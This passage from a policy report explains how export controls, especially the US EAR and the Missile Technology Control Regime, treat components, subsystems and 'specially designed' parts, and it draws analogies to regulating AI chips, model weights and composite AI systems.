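# How export controls treat components, subsystems and small amounts of controlled content, and what this suggests for AI

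## Export controls and the problem of parts

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, where they may go and who may have them. Governments usually publish a control list of items that need a licence before export. In the United States the main agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The purposes stated in *Part 730*, the introduction to BIS's regulations, include national security, foreign policy and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A few of its controls are meant to keep scarce commodities in the country. Many of the items on the list are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military applications. For example, a machine tool may be able to cut parts for a car or for a missile.

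Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user (the person or organisation that will ultimately receive the item) and the end use (what they will do with it). Only a relatively small percentage of the transactions that BIS regulates need a licence application, because many items are not on the control list, others need a licence for only a few countries, and standing exceptions cover some of the rest.

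The word "export" has a broader meaning in US law than in ordinary speech. In BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US regulations, it covers any shipment or transmission out of the country. It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. (A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.) An engineer in Texas who explains a controlled process to a visiting colleague from abroad has, in law, exported it to the colleague's country. A re-export is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country, as when a car maker sells its imported lathe to a missile plant in the same city.

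BIS's regulations generally do not cover technology and software that their owners have made available to the public without restriction, or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. One exception is files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm frame, which remain controlled even when someone posts them on the open internet.

### Four groups of supplier states

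Each government writes its own list into its own law, but much of the content comes from four international groups.

The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It focuses on rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and on related equipment, software and technology. Members share a control list and an export policy, which is strictest for complete systems and their major subsystems. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, has one set of guidelines for items exclusively for nuclear use and another for dual-use items with nuclear applications (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The Australia Group, made up of 42 countries and the European Union, harmonises controls on exports that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons (Australia Group, 2026).

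The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies generally. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States and Russia. It also reports that in 2025 the participants revised control-list entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and removed entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

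These groups do not issue licences. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legally binding obligations. It has no mechanism for verifying compliance and takes every decision by consensus. The Australia Group's participants likewise control their own licensing and enforcement. A buyer who approaches suppliers in six countries therefore deals with six licensing systems, which use similar lists but make separate decisions.

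### The two US systems

In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through BIS, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else, from civilian goods to some exclusively military items that do not warrant control under the ITAR. Items under the State Department's exclusive control are not subject to the EAR, so an exporter must first determine which system applies. This matters for parts because the two systems treat a controlled part inside a larger product differently.

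The EAR's own list is the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 738* describes its ten categories, such as electronics, computers, and aerospace and propulsion. Each category has the same five groups: equipment, assemblies and components; test and production equipment; materials; software; and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A001, which includes certain semiconductors, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The remaining digits place the entry among the national security controls and give its position in the sequence. The list therefore includes components in their own right, in the same group as finished equipment.

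BIS illustrates the next step with an invented entry. An exporter wants to send Chad an item worth $10,000 that is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons for control, has a mark for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism. A single mark means the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments covers shipments only up to $5,000 for this entry, so the exporter must check whether another exception applies.

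Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List are classified as EAR99. Ordinary parts often fall into this class. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence, but BIS warns that even low-technology consumer goods may need one if they are bound for an embargoed country or an end user of concern, or will be put to a prohibited end use.

### A refused buyer orders the parts

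Suppose a buyer wants an unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The manufacturer applies for an export licence, and its government refuses. The buyer then orders an engine from a company in a second country and a flight computer from a company in a third, and has a boatbuilder at home mould the wings. Each seller receives an order for one item with many civilian uses, and no official sees all the orders. A year later the buyer has the aircraft, possibly without any seller having broken a rule.

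MTCR members have a partial remedy for this kind of shopping around. A member considering exporting a listed item that another member has already denied is expected to consult that member first. But the consultation is tied to the denied item, so refusing to export a whole aircraft does not by itself trigger consultation over a flight computer that performs slightly below the listed figure.

Governments write control lists in precise terms, which helps honest exporters but makes the problem worse. BIS defends the length and technical detail of the EAR by arguing that precise, objective criteria let exporters classify their own goods, while broader wording would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. The same criteria also show a buyer who has been refused exactly which goods are controlled.

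Governments have responded in part with catch-all controls, which are licence requirements on unlisted items because of their known or suspected end use or end user. The MTCR has required its members to have them since 2003. A catch-all control depends on somebody knowing or suspecting the purpose, and the seller of a single engine may have no idea. It supplements rules about parts and can't replace them. A government that wants its controls to hold against the refused buyer still has to settle four questions:

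1. Which parts are listed? If the list stops at complete aircraft, the engine is free to go. If it extends to every bolt, it catches half of ordinary trade. Between these extremes a government can list major subsystems by name, list components above some level of performance, or use a general phrase. BIS does the last of these in entry 2B992, which covers certain machine tools for making optical-quality surfaces together with "specially designed" parts and components for them. Everything then hangs on what "specially designed" means.

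2. When does a listed part make the whole product controlled? A European firm might build a civil aircraft around one controlled American sensor. The US government could claim a say over every later sale of that aircraft, or none, or a say only when American content passes a certain share of the value. Under the EAR the answer varies: some kinds of US content count in any quantity, and the rest count only above a set percentage.

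3. When does a controlled tool make its output controlled? A foreign factory can make a product that contains no American parts at all and still depend on American machinery or software to make it. If control stops at the machinery, the factory's products go wherever its owner likes. If it extends to the products, the United States is regulating goods that have never been on its soil, made by people who may owe it nothing.

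4. When do many small pieces count as one large one? Shipments that each fall under a threshold may together exceed it, and so may machines that work together after delivery. The regulator has to decide what to add up and over what boundary, whether that is a single shipment, a building, a customer or a network. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it, adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads.

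A lenient answer to one of these questions can undo a strict answer to another. A strict list of controlled subsystems achieves little if a buyer can import the machines that make them, and a carefully set threshold for one large computer achieves little if ten small ones can do the same job.

### Why the same questions arise for AI

An AI chip is a high-performance processor that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips are components that manufacturers build into servers, which operators link into data centres, so a limit on the power of one chip raises the question of how to count many weaker ones. Chips are also tools for producing model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. This raises the question of whether weights should count as controlled because controlled chips produced them. BIS added a rule to that effect to the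 EAR in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and formally did so in November 2026, as BIS notes.

The closest counterpart to the refused buyer's aircraft is a composite AI system, assembled from several models, tools and programs that may each fall below any regulatory threshold. A developer might combine a general language model with a specialised scientific model, a search tool and a program that executes code, and obtain abilities that none of them has alone. Unlike an aircraft engine, each piece is a file that costs almost nothing to copy and does not have to be shipped through customs. Many of the pieces may already be public, which would generally put them outside the EAR.

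### Control of transfers and approval of products

Export law governs transfers across borders or to foreign persons. A medicines regulator examines a drug to decide whether a company may sell it at all, but BIS makes no such decision about a chip or a program. An American company may design a controlled chip in California, sell it to a customer in Ohio and let the customer run it there, without an export licence. BIS states that sending technology or software from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person is not an export, and neither is shipping an item from one state to another.

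An export licensing officer weighs the recipient, and can therefore approve an item for one country and refuse the identical item for another without any change in the item's safety. A domestic approval body would have to ask whether the product is acceptable for anyone. Its review would also need a trigger other than export, such as the product's release or its first use by customers.

The boundary is not always clear. The rules on deemed exports control some conversations inside American laboratories, and the EAR restrict what US persons may do anywhere in the world to help with nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons. Remote use of a product has been harder to classify. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity did not by itself make a company subject to the EAR, because the company shipped nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale's client note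 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that advice. Even that rule is aimed at access by companies with headquarters or parent companies in particular foreign places.

Export law has long-established techniques for naming parts, measuring content and adding up small pieces, and a legislature could borrow them for a domestic AI law. It offers much less guidance on whether a government should review a system before release. If an American company assembles a composite AI system from American programs, and only Americans in the United States use it, there is no export to license, however capable the system is.

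## What the missile regime lists: complete missiles, subsystems and parts

The officials who drafted the missile regime's thresholds expected buyers who were refused missiles to turn to parts. Speier, who took part in the negotiations of 1982 to 1987 for the US Defense Department, describes them in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). Tom Karako's brief for the think tank CSIS, *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), reprints Speier's description of a working group that met in June 1983 to decide which missiles counted as nuclear-capable. The group suggested prohibiting exports of complete missiles, complete factories for making them and possibly major subsystems. Buyers would then have to assemble missiles out of "smaller bits and pieces", which Speier called a difficult undertaking, and the plan relied on that difficulty to hold them back.

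The group's figures describe a missile that could carry a simple nuclear bomb. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. It based the 300 km range on the Korean peninsula, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. It also set an accuracy figure of 10 km, the distance from the target within which half of the missiles fired would land. With a larger error, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage.

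All three figures are still in the regime's control list, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). The March 2024 edition changed only the entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy. The European Union drew on that edition when it revised its own control list in 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

### Category I: complete systems and major subsystems

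The Annex divides its entries into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, consists of Items 1 and 2. Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that meet the 500 kg payload and 300 km range thresholds, whatever their purpose. It includes space launchers, research rockets, target drones and reconnaissance drones as well as ballistic and cruise missiles. The MTCR explains that civilian rockets are included because the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile.

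Item 1 also includes the factories specially designed to make these systems and the software that coordinates more than one of their subsystems. When a manned aircraft is converted to fly without a pilot, Item 1 covers the software that connects the conversion equipment to the rest of the aircraft. The Annex therefore controls some of the means of joining parts together as well as the parts.

Item 2 covers complete subsystems "usable in" an Item 1 system, including equipment suited to that use even if nobody designed it for it.

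| Item 2 subsystem | Threshold, if any | Designs that governments may treat as Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rocket stages | None | None |
| Re-entry vehicles, with their heat shields, heat sinks and electronics | None | Those for non-weapon payloads |
| Solid-propellant and hybrid rocket motors | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | None |
| Liquid-propellant engines and gel motors | Same figure, for the propulsion system they go into | Small satellite engines with a vacuum thrust of at most 1 kilonewton |
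| Guidance sets | Accuracy of 3.33% of range or better | Those for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km |
| Thrust vector control, which steers a rocket by redirecting its exhaust | None | Those for rockets outside Item 1 |
| Arming, fuzing and firing mechanisms | None | Those for systems outside Item 1 |

Total impulse is average thrust multiplied by burn time, so a motor that averages 55,000 newtons for 20 seconds delivers 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set measures the vehicle's position and velocity, calculates corrections and sends commands to the flight controls. Its accuracy threshold, 3.33% of range, is the 1983 figure expressed as a proportion, since 3.33% of 300 km is about 10 km.

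The two propulsion entries treat small pieces differently. An exporter of liquid engines has to consider the propulsion system the engines are designed for, so several small engines meant to work together can exceed the figure. The solid-motor entry has no such wording and on its face measures each motor separately. Two motors of 0.6 million newton-seconds each would fall below the figure, although together they exceed it. A stage built from those motors has its own entry.

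The exceptions in the last column exist because many of these subsystems have ordinary military or civilian uses. Fighter aircraft and short-range rockets both need guidance sets, for example. A government may treat such an export as Category II if the buyer supplies a statement of end use and the quantity is appropriate to that use. Suppose an air force with 20 aircraft orders 25 guidance sets. The extra five could plausibly be spares, but an order for 200 would suggest that most were meant for another use. The quantity limit lets the licensing officer check the order without relying on the buyer's word, though it works less well if the buyer splits the order among suppliers in several countries.

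### Category II: from ball bearings to test stands

Category II has fifteen numbered items. They cover propulsion parts, propellants, structural materials, navigation, flight control, avionics, launch support, computers, electronic converters, test equipment, simulation, stealth and protection against nuclear effects, as well as some complete systems and subsystems that do not meet the criteria for Category I.

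Many entries describe a part by its performance and dimensions. The entry on radial ball bearings covers only those with a very fine manufacturing tolerance, an inner diameter between 12 and 50 mm, an outer diameter between 25 and 100 mm and a width between 10 and 20 mm. The entry on small jet engines sets limits on thrust, fuel consumption, weight and rotor diameter, and excludes larger engines with civil certification. It also covers engines designed or modified for long-range unmanned aircraft, regardless of these limits. Governments may allow exports of the listed engines as part of a manned aircraft or in quantities suitable for spare parts.

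A few entries deal with combinations directly:

- Vibration test machines, which engineers use to check that equipment can survive a launch, come under control at a force of 50 kilonewtons. The Annex also lists the support structures and electronics that join several smaller machines into a system with that combined force.
- Certain simulation computers come under control only when the exporter supplies them together with listed missile-design software.
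- If a metal powder is a blend of grain sizes and one of those sizes meets the control figures, the whole mixture is controlled. A seller cannot free fine zirconium powder by blending it with coarse powder.
- The flight-control item includes design technology for integrating an aircraft's body, engine and control surfaces, even though a buyer may have obtained each of these separately.

These entries show that drafters can control an assembly by listing it, but they did so case by case, for combinations they had already recognised as important.

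The last two items cover equipment that falls just short of Category I. Item 19 covers any other complete rocket or unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. It also covers certain unmanned aircraft that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, with no minimum range, because they could deliver chemical or biological agents. Item 20 covers stages for Item 19 systems, and rocket motors and engines with a total impulse between 841,000 and 1.1 million newton-seconds.

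### How governments treat an application

The regime's Guidelines, which the US government reprints in its *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports regardless of their purpose. On the rare occasions when a government approves one, it must first obtain binding undertakings from the recipient's government and take responsibility itself for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only for its stated purpose. Until further notice, members may not authorise the transfer of factories that make Category I items. Karako's CSIS brief attributes this stricter rule to the fact that a factory creates a new supplier.

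Each government decides case by case whether to approve exports of Category II items. It considers the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item would contribute to a delivery system, the recipient's assurances and the risk of diversion to terrorists. Most Category II items have uses other than missiles, so governments have more freedom to approve them.

If a government judges that the buyer intends an item for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies to anything in the Annex and to any missile, listed or not. Ozga (1994), writing soon after members added this provision, explained that chemical and biological warheads fit on rockets far below the 500 kg and 300 km figures. A government can therefore apply the presumption to missiles below those figures, but only if it has information about the buyer's intent.

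### Trading payload for range

The Annex requires governments to consider a vehicle's ability to trade range against payload when they decide its category, because a vehicle that carries less can usually carry more fuel and fly further. The range and payload in an exporter's sales brochure therefore do not settle the category.

Suppose a maker advertises an unmanned aircraft as carrying 600 kg for 250 km, which is below the 300 km threshold. It burns 1 kg of fuel per kilometre and takes off with 250 kg of fuel. The owner then replaces 100 kg of payload with an extra tank holding 100 kg of fuel. The take-off weight is unchanged, but the aircraft now carries 500 kg for 350 km and meets both Category I thresholds. This calculation ignores the tank's weight and volume, but it shows why an officer has to ask what the airframe could do.

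The Annex also defines range and payload, so exporters cannot choose convenient definitions. Range is the maximum one-way distance the vehicle can fly with full tanks on the most fuel-efficient flight profile, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of the radio link. Payload is everything the vehicle carries that it does not need in order to keep flying. For a cruise missile, this includes the warhead, countermeasures and removable supports.

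Members of the regime initially disagreed about how to calculate a missile's range. France and Britain sold the United Arab Emirates a version of the Storm Shadow cruise missile called Black Shaheen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* recounts that the sellers calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 km. The United States calculated it at altitude, got more than 400 km and considered the sale a violation. In 2002, fifteen years after adopting the 300 km threshold, the members standardised how to calculate a cruise missile's range.

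A capability test can also cover items that governments would rather sell. Germany is now buying Israel's Arrow 3, a defensive interceptor, but Karako complains that a restrictive reading of the regime had blocked its export on the grounds that a buyer could turn its booster into an offensive missile.

### Missiles specified just under the line

Manufacturers can also design missiles to stay below a published threshold. China is not an MTCR member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines. According to Quwa's *Pakistani Munitions*, the CM-302 anti-ship missile that China exports has a range of 280 km, while the versions used by Chinese forces reach 460 to 500 km. Quwa reports that the shorter range is understood to keep the missile within China's export norms, which broadly match the MTCR figures.

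A seller can avoid the controls on complete missiles more fully by cutting range than by cutting payload. A missile that carries 450 kg for 400 km falls outside Item 1 but within Item 19. If its range is cut to 280 km, it generally falls outside both entries for complete systems, whatever its warhead weighs. The trade-off rule still applies, so a heavy payload can be a problem for the seller because a lighter one might extend the range past 300 km. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Prioritizes Short-Range, Nuclear-Capable Missiles* lists Pakistan's Ghaznavi with a range of 290 km and a reported payload capacity of 800 kg. With a 500 kg warhead, it would very probably fly more than 300 km.

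The Ghaznavi is thought to derive from China's M-11, the export version of a missile that CSIS's *DF-11* lists with a range of 280 to 300 km and a payload of 500 to 800 kg. The United States did not treat such figures as decisive. It imposed sanctions in 1991 and again in 1993 over transfers of M-11-related equipment to Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 1993 sanctions were of the type for Category II items, so Washington could respond without proving the transfer of a complete Category I missile.

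The line limited what some suppliers delivered, since a navy that buys the CM-302 gets less than two-thirds of the range of the Chinese original. It was also used outside the regime. The United States and South Korea wrote 300 km and 500 kg into their 1997 agreement on South Korean missiles, later raised the range limit, and dropped all limits in 2021. But the difference between 280 km and 300 km matters far more in law than on a battlefield, and a buyer who can lighten the warhead or enlarge the fuel tank may recover some of the missing range.

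### The American reinterpretations for large drones

Large surveillance drones have caused the most difficulty for the 1987 figures. They can carry heavy loads over long distances, so many of them fall under Item 1 alongside cruise missiles. In March 2018 the United States proposed to its partners that they treat some slower drones as Category II. Some members still disagreed after more than two years of meetings, which blocked the proposal because the regime decides by consensus. In July 2020 the United States adopted the change alone, saying it would treat a selected subset of Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk as drones the policy would affect.

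Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, made the official case as the responsible assistant secretary of state. He argued that a benchmark from the 1980s now caught drones that posed no comparable nuclear threat, and that members were turning down sales that less scrupulous suppliers outside the regime then made. He also pointed out that the regime's presumption of denial was not a prohibition. The United States had already exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles, advanced combat drones, drone factories and production technology would keep the old treatment.

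The textual argument is weaker than Ford made it sound. The Guidelines allow Category I exports "only on rare occasions", but his policy set aside the presumption for a whole class in advance. Speed is also an imperfect way to separate drones from missiles. The handbook gives cruise missile speeds from about 610 km/h upwards, so the policy had to exclude cruise missiles by name. The handbook also notes that operators have converted other unmanned aircraft to carry warheads, in effect making them cruise missiles for that mission. However, the research organisation RAND played down the risk of conversion in studies in 2014 and 2018, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any country was trying it.

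Vann Van Diepen, who had led US work on the regime for many years, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that critics said the 2020 decision could weaken the regime by giving exporters more ways around it.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 it also gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners, but retained the presumption of denial. On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The speed threshold therefore no longer matters. The regime has always exempted manned aircraft, so treating large drones like them removes the strong presumption of denial altogether. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control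 pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed US official who wanted the United States to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Turkey is a member of the regime, so some of that competition came from inside it. In the discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako argued that drones are aircraft, and that fighter sales already carry conditions on human rights, security and the protection of technology. His brief adds that Chinese drones come without the end-user restrictions that the United States attaches.

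Those conditions leave more to the judgement of the selling government. The Washington Institute (2025), which supported the change, noted that it was not yet clear whether the change would come with principles on which drones could go to which buyers. The analogy also works for any weapon that armies now use routinely with conventional warheads, as Van Diepen argued about missiles. Karako's CSIS brief extends it to missiles, proposing a strong presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range ones. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies. Karako reads the September 2025 policy itself as applying only to drones.

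## Legal tests that link parts and finished products

The missile regime lists stages, motors and guidance sets by name, but no list can name every pump, circuit and bracket that goes into a missile. Governments cover the unnamed parts with general phrases such as "specially designed", which make a part's legal status depend on its connection to a listed product. They also need rules for listed parts that end up inside unlisted products. Small differences in wording matter a great deal in both kinds of rule.

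### Three degrees of connection in the missile regime

The MTCR Annex defines three phrases for the connection between an item and a missile, and its entries use one or another of them.

"Specially designed" is the narrowest test. It covers items whose development gave them unique properties that distinguish them for a predetermined purpose. Equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use, and a machine is specially designed to make one type of component only if it cannot make other types.

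"Designed or modified" covers items made to suit a particular application, even if they have other uses. The Annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also handle corrosive fluids that are not propellants. That second use would take the pump outside "specially designed", but it still counts as "designed or modified" for a missile.

"Usable in" and "capable of" are the widest tests because they require only that an item be suitable for the purpose. Any memory circuit made to a military specification would be "capable of" operating in a guidance system, whatever its manufacturer intended.

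To apply "usable in", an exporter only has to examine the item. "Designed or modified" also requires some knowledge of the item's history, and "specially designed" requires the exporter to consider everything else the item could do. One genuine alternative use can take an item out of "specially designed", the narrowest phrase. This is a serious gap for factory equipment, since many machines can make more than one thing. The Annex narrows the gap by also covering production equipment modified for the purpose.

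The widest phrase, "usable in", has the opposite problem of covering too much. The memory circuit example suggests that if every entry used it, the regime would control a large amount of ordinary electronics. The Annex therefore tends to combine it with other limits. In Item 2, for example, it applies to a short list of complete subsystems.

US regulations copy the MTCR's definition of "usable in" almost word for word for missile-related entries. The United States wrote its own, much longer test for "specially designed".

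### The American test: catch, then release

BIS defines "specially designed" in part 772 of the EAR, and the test applies only where an entry on the Commerce Control List uses that term. Entry 2A226, for example, does not use it. The entry covers valves of at least 5 mm with a bellows seal and certain aluminium or nickel linings. An exporter checks the valve's size, seal and materials, and the designer's purpose is irrelevant.

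Where the phrase does appear, the exporter works through two paragraphs in order. Officials call them the "catch" and the "release".

The catch has two branches. Under paragraph (a)(1), an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance or function that the entry describes. The EAR illustrate this with entry 1A007, which covers equipment for setting off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that could trigger a bomb, but it falls outside the entry because it works only at short range and its coding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually requires. A transmitter developed with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be covered.

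Paragraph (a)(2) is much wider than (a)(1), but applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. It covers any of these that are for use in or with a product on the Commerce Control List or the Munitions List, even if they have no special properties. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that (a)(1) is the entire test for complete products and raw materials.

Paragraph (b) then releases any part caught by (a) that qualifies under at least one of six headings. In the table, "lightly controlled" means an entry that applies only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lowest level of control on the list.

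| Release | The part escapes if | What the exporter relies on |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | The government has formally placed it in an entry that does not use "specially designed", or in EAR99 | The official ruling |
| (b)(2) | It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder | The kind of part it is |
| (b)(3) | It matches a part used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production | A comparison of the two parts |
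| (b)(4) | Its developers knew it would go into controlled products and also into unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Documents from the time of development |
| (b)(5) | Its developers had no particular product or type of product in mind | Documents from the time of development |
| (b)(6) | Its developers meant it for both lightly controlled and EAR99 products, or for EAR99 products alone | Documents from the time of development |

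The ITAR have a parallel definition, reproduced in eCFR's *Specially designed*. It has the same two-part catch and the same releases except (b)(6), but its tests refer only to the Munitions List. Suppose a valve fits both a fighter aircraft on the Munitions List and a military truck controlled by the Commerce Department, and both vehicles are in production. Because the truck is not on the Munitions List, the production release takes the valve out of the ITAR definition. The EAR's production release does not apply, because it requires the truck to be unlisted or only lightly controlled, and it is neither.

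BIS warns that many parts not controlled under the ITAR's "specially designed" test are controlled under its own. An exporter may have to apply the definition three times: to the Munitions List, to the "600 series" entries that cover less sensitive military items, and to the rest of the Commerce Control List.

### A bolt and a bracket

Suppose a company designs and makes a bolt, in an expensive alloy, for one type of military aircraft. Paragraph (a)(2) covers the bolt because it is a part for use in a listed product, but (b)(2) releases it because it is a fastener. According to BIS, the bolt's material, the purpose for which it was developed and the product in which it is used do not matter. The exporter may check (b)(2) first and stop there. Once released, the bolt needs a licence only if another entry covers it or if its destination, user or end use is restricted. The ITAR contain the same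 release.

The same company also makes a custom bracket that holds a fuel pump in that aircraft. In this example, no Munitions List entry covers the bracket. It is no more sophisticated than the bolt, but entry 9A610.x on the Commerce Control List covers parts "specially designed" for military aircraft without naming them. The bracket meets paragraph (a)(2) of the definition, so it is specially designed unless one of the releases applies. No official has ruled on the part, and brackets are not listed in (b)(2). BIS does not let exporters add parts to that list because they consider them insignificant. No civilian product uses the bracket, and the company's drawings show that its engineers designed it only for the military aircraft. The bracket is therefore specially designed and comes under the national security and regional stability controls that generally apply to 600 series parts.

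Changes in the facts can reverse the result:

- A manufacturer of lightly controlled civil aircraft adopts the same bracket and puts its aircraft into production. The bracket now qualifies under (b)(3), although its designers never intended a civil use.
- A bracket for civil aircraft already exists, and the company reshapes it solely to fit the military airframe. It still counts as "equivalent" to the civil part and escapes under (b)(3). If the company also strengthens it to carry a heavier pump, its performance has changed and it no longer qualifies. BIS draws the same distinction between a fuel pump reshaped to fit a space and one rebuilt in stronger materials to pump at higher pressure.
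- The company planned from the start to sell the bracket to both military and civil manufacturers, but has lost its records. It cannot use (b)(4), which requires documents from the development period such as marketing plans, contracts or declarations in patent applications.

The MTCR's definition could give a different answer for the original bracket. Suppose the bracket would also hold a pump in a crop-spraying aircraft, although nobody has ever used it that way. The MTCR's manufacturing example depends on what a machine is capable of making. By that reasoning, the bracket would not be specially designed, because it has a possible second use. Under the EAR, a possible use does not matter until a manufacturer puts it into production or a document shows that the designers planned for it. "Specially designed" therefore covers more parts in American law than in the MTCR's own text.

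BIS deliberately exempted the bolt but not the bracket, although a foreign air force would learn little from either. BIS says in its account of the rule that it avoided subjective criteria such as "insignificant". Its 2012 draft included the broader terms "other fasteners" and "basic hardware", but it removed them because exporters might read them too generously. A company with a trivial part outside the closed list can ask for a ruling under (b)(1), but the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense must all agree.

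### What the 2013 reform was meant to fix

The two American definitions date from a reform that took effect on 15 October 2013, following a review of export controls that President Obama ordered in August 2009. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) set out the resulting changes for aircraft and gas turbine engines, the first groups of items to move.

Before the reform, the Munitions List included general controls on parts "specifically designed or modified" for a defence article, so a minor part of a military aircraft could fall under the same law as the aircraft's most sensitive equipment. The reform aimed to keep on the list only items that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage or otherwise warrant such control, and to move less sensitive military items to the new 600 series under the EAR. The government expected this to help American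 and allied forces work together and to strengthen American industry. It also wanted to give licensing officials more time for the transactions that worried them most.

The shared definition was meant to make the line between controlled and uncontrolled parts predictable, and BIS described it as a series of simple yes/no questions. Some companies wanted a "positive" list, which names or describes every controlled part instead of relying on a general phrase. BIS agreed with that goal but did not want to remove controls by accident during the move, so it carried most of the old general controls over to the 600 series. It did name a few types of part that go into a ".y" paragraph and face only anti-terrorism controls, even if they are specially designed for a military product.

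BIS presented most of the releases as clearer statements of existing policy. The ITAR already exempted some parts that had entered normal commercial use, and officials had long treated a part made for both civil and military products as dual-use. The main change was that an exporter who claimed a part had always had two purposes now needed documents from the time of its design. BIS acknowledged that many companies saw this as more aggressive than the old approach, but defended it as better for national security and easier to follow.

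Several companies objected that nobody still had the development records for parts designed decades earlier. BIS replied that a truly commercial part would probably have gone into commercial production by then and could use (b)(3), which requires no knowledge of the part's history. That works for most old parts, but not for those designed for both civilian and military customers and bought only by the military.

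Under the production release, a part designed for a weapon can lose its controlled status through later commercial use. BIS accepts this drawback and puts the burden on the government to list the part by name if it should still be controlled.

### When a listed part goes into an unlisted product

Under the MTCR, a part can also determine how the finished product is classified. If a system contains a Category I item, the whole system is Category I, unless that item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated".

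A research rocket that carries 100 kg for 200 km is well below both thresholds in Item 1. But if its maker uses a solid-propellant motor above the Item 2 threshold, the rocket becomes Category I and its export faces the strong presumption of denial. Without this rule, a buyer could order the rocket and remove the motor.

The exception is narrow because removal must be impossible, not just expensive or inconvenient. The word "duplicated" also extends the rule to a buyer who leaves the motor in place and copies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Technology Control Regime* reproduces the 1993 American guidelines, which contain the same inheritance rule. Where a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, those guidelines also require the recipient government to promise not to pass on the items, or any replicas or derivatives, without US consent.

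Category II items do not change the status of the product that contains them. A civilian machine does not become a missile item because it contains one of the ball bearings listed in the Annex. In some cases the regime has gone further and relaxed the controls on a part because of the product it is in. Under the 1996 Annex, for instance, governments could allow certain listed propellant valves and pumps to be exported as part of a satellite.

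The European Union's dual-use list takes a more flexible approach. It puts the controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the MTCR and the other supplier groups into a single document. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2004)339* (2004) reproduces an edition with a general note on controlled components inside uncontrolled goods. The note is meant to stop such exports from defeating the purpose of the controls. It applies when two conditions are met:

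1. The controlled component, or several of them together, is the "principal element" of the goods.
2. It can feasibly be removed or used for other purposes.

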